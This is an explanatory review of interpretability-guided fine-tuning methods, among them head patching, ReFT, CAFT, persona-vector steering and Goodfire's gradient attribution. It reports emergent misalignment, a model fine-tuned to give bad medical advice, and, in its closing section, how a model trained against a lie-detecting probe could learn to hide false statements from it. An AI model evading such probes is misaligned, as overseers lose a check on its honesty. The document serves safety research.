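Fine-tuning can also improve a skill that it doesn't target. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. The model was right 66 per cent of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 per cent of the time.

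Using path patching, the researchers found 72 attention heads that gave Llama-7B's full accuracy when they set all the other heads to their averages. Some of these heads work out where in the text the right object is, others pass that position along, and a last group copies the object found there. The researchers then tried the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
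|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1 per cent at most, so the original circuit survived. Prakash and colleagues stress that it recovers at least 88 per cent of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, though most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Of the 16 percentage points that arithmetic training added, the 72 heads alone account for 6 or 7. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads, which contained roughly the original 72 and did the same jobs. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened the old circuit and added new heads to it.

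The researchers copied activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same text, to see which step had improved. Copying only the attention heads that fetch the object made Llama-7B as accurate as the fine-tuned model. This worked even with FLoat-7B, whose fine-tuning could change every weight, so the two models must still have represented objects in much the same way.

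That finding covers only one skill in one family of models from 2023, and Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks are needed to show whether the pattern is typical. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives a similar account, describing post-training as tuning a mechanism that the model had already acquired in pretraining.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model by copying heads

If fine-tuning leaves the old mechanisms in place, a repair may only need to restore them. In an exploratory 2026 experiment, a researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran both it and the original model on the same question, and replaced some of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's. A search over 1,008 components (attention heads and slices of feed-forward blocks) selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

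A language model then judged the answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which method had produced them:

| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe answers placed in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

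The direction was the difference between the two models' average activations. Removing it from the fine-tuned model helped a little, and adding it to the original model did even less. With the direction added, the original model still wrote safe answers to 9 of 15 questions, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random direction of the same size. A multiple-choice score suggested a larger effect, with the original model's lead for safe answers over unsafe ones falling from 25.1 points to −0.2.

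Copying heads has an advantage in this comparison because the copied activations contain what the original model worked out for that particular question, whereas removing a direction makes the same edit for every question. Copying also requires running both models at once, and anyone who has the original could use it instead, unless they want to keep something else the fine-tuning taught. On the multiple-choice score, the chosen heads gained 8.0 points and 17 random components gained 1.5, so the choice of heads mattered. But the chosen heads also added 4.3 points on unrelated science questions, which suggests that part of the gain had nothing to do with medicine.

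The components that training changed most were not the ones that had the largest effect when copied, so choosing components by weight changes alone would have picked the wrong ones. The method also raised safe answers on Llama-3.1-8B from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the researcher loosened one of the search settings. Because there were so few questions and only one training run per model, the large gap between the results of copying heads and removing a direction is more reliable than the exact numbers.

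### Choosing what to train

The most direct way to combine surgery with fine-tuning is to find the responsible components and train only those. Guo and colleagues did this with whole feed-forward blocks to make models forget which sports athletes play. TNF-DA, a method from Zhou and colleagues, identifies the neurons that contribute most to a fact, freezes most of the model's other parameters, and fine-tunes those neurons on the new version of the fact. Because facts with similar relations share neurons, the method also adds training examples built around the relation to keep the change from spreading to other facts.

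They report better generalisation and specificity than earlier fine-tuning methods. It is hard to know how much of this improvement comes from choosing the neurons, because the added examples could have helped on their own, as extra examples did for Gangadhar and Stratos.

Another problem is that researchers usually locate components before fine-tuning, which may bring in others, as it did with the extra heads in the box-tracking circuits. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) therefore tries to predict which components will matter after fine-tuning, and trains those. On four tasks, choosing components this way produced circuits closer to those of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B than choosing them from the model before fine-tuning did. This comparison treats the fully fine-tuned model as the ideal, which makes sense for task performance, but people often choose surgery to avoid full fine-tuning's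 effects on the model's other behaviour.

### Learning a change to activations

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which appeared in 2024, freezes all the weights and trains a small change to the activations. It builds on distributed alignment search, but instead of copying an activation's position along a direction from another input, it learns what the new position should be. The main version, LoReFT, uses

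h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few directions of length 1, at right angles to one another. Rh is the activation's current position along those directions, and the formula replaces it with a new position, Wh + b. Suppose R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1), b = 1 and the activation is (2, 3). The current position is 2 and the new one is 3 + 1 = 4, so the result is (4, 3). Gradient descent learns R, W and b from examples, as it would learn the two small matrices in LoRA.

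LoReFT scored higher than LoRA on AxBench, the test of steering text towards a concept. Interpretability contributes less to LoReFT than to the other combined methods. It supplies the form of the edit, but developers choose the layers and tokens by trial and error, and the directions are learned during training. As with distributed alignment search, a learned direction may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour.

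### Removing a concept during training

Training data is often consistent with more than one behaviour, and the model may learn the wrong one. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer who notices this can add examples of good behaviour to the training data. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended for cases where the developer has no such examples or doesn't know what the bad behaviour will look like.

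The CAFT method first looks for directions that stand for unwanted concepts. One way to find them is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract its old activations from its new ones, and extract the directions in which these differences vary most. The other is to use sparse autoencoder features. In both cases, someone reads the texts that score highest or lowest on each direction and decides which directions to block. For the insecure-code models, the blocked directions included some that responded to crime, violence and secrets.

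The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the same data while projecting those directions out of its activations. Changes along those directions no longer reach the later layers, so they don't affect the training error. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal to strengthen the concept at that point in the network, and the later layers have to learn the task without it. After training, they remove the projection and the model runs as normal. SHIFT, by contrast, has to keep removing the unwanted features whenever the classifier runs.

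Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CAFT made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6 times rarer in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code. To check whether CAFT only slowed learning, the researchers also trained models normally on fewer examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than normally trained models that wrote insecure code at the same rate. Blocking the directions that people had picked also worked better than blocking random or top-ranked ones.

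CAFT also helped with multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading clue gave the right answer in every training example. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun on grammatical grounds, while gender and profession always went together in the training data. The researchers tested the models on questions where the clue gave the wrong answer. In some settings, accuracy was near zero after ordinary fine-tuning and near 100 per cent with CAFT. CAFT failed on a task that mixed questions about subject–verb agreement with questions about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate features for two such similar kinds of grammar.

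kh4dien and colleagues say that adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better on emergent misalignment, so CAFT is mainly for problems where nobody can supply them. Reading the directions takes a lot of human work, and automated labelling did not do it as well. The version that compares activations also requires training the model twice. And blocking one bad lesson doesn't guarantee a good one, since the model may find a way round the projection or learn some other shortcut that nobody thought to block.

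### Adding a trait during training

In 2025, researchers tried what looks like the opposite by adding a persona vector, the direction for a character trait such as sycophancy, to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. This also reduced how much of the unwanted trait the model picked up.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data is easiest to match when the model's position along the trait's direction is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning will push the position up by 4. If the researcher adds 4 during training, the position is already 5, so training does not move it. When the researcher removes that 4 after training, the model is back at 1.

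So adding a trait and blocking it both remove the pressure to learn it, but they carry different risks. Steering requires the right dose. If the researcher adds only 2 in this example, training will still supply the other 2, and if the researcher adds 6, training will push the model to −1. CAFT has no dose to set, but the later layers lose all the information along that direction, including any that the task needs.

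### Goodfire's case for steering training

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in their use, argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again without seeing what the model is learning. It proposes working out what each training example would teach the model and letting the developer choose which of those things it learns.

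Its illustration is a text in which the model solves simple maths problems while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths and also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire scores each sparse autoencoder feature by

average over the tokens of f × (d · g)

where f is the feature's value, d is its direction and g is the gradient, the change in activations that training is asking for. If a feature has a value of 2 and d · g is 0.3, its score at that token is 0.6. The list of high-scoring features shows what the example would strengthen. In this case it includes features for pirate speech and also some that nobody would have predicted, such as one for sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then object in plain language to the pirate talk, and a training algorithm would leave it out.

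Goodfire reports that removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning to talk like a pirate, because the data still rewards pirate talk and the model finds another way to represent it. CAFT also blocks the concept in the activations, but its developers worry that the model could get around this in a similar way. Goodfire says some algorithms avoid the problem, but its essay doesn't describe one for this example. Goodfire also acknowledges that current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

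### Could a model learn to evade the probe?

A common objection to such plans is that training against an interpretability tool may make the tool unreliable. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect false statements and then trains the model to lower the probe's score. The model could learn to make fewer false statements, or it could learn to represent them in a way that the probe doesn't detect. Both changes lower the score, and gradient descent doesn't inherently favour the first. In the second case, the model would still make false statements and the developer could no longer rely on the probe to find them.

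The objection applies less to CAFT, which never rewards the model for a low reading on a detector, than to another combined method, which Belinkov describes in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*. His group found features connected with dangerous requests, such as how to make a virus, and fine-tuned a model to stop activating them. Belinkov says that this made the model less risky and kept it useful, but his talk gives no figures. A model could in principle satisfy this training by moving the same knowledge to other features.

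Goodfire accepts that simple versions of probe training fail in this way. In its own work on reducing false statements, it runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes text written by the model in training, and uses the probe's output as the reward. Because the reward doesn't depend on the training model's own activations, that model can improve it only by writing different text. Goodfire says that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model's own activations.

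That is encouraging, but the essay gives no error rates and comes from the company that built the method. Even with a frozen copy, the model could learn to write false statements that the copy's probe misses, and a developer could discover this only by checking facts some other way.

Another objection is that training a model against interpretability tools makes them less useful as a final check on the finished model, which is how some researchers hope to use them. Goodfire suggests keeping the tools separate, with quick ones such as sparse autoencoders for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that the two sets would not be fully independent, because the most successful tools so far all rest on the same assumption about how networks represent features. If a model learned to represent something in a way that breaks this assumption,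 both sets could miss it.
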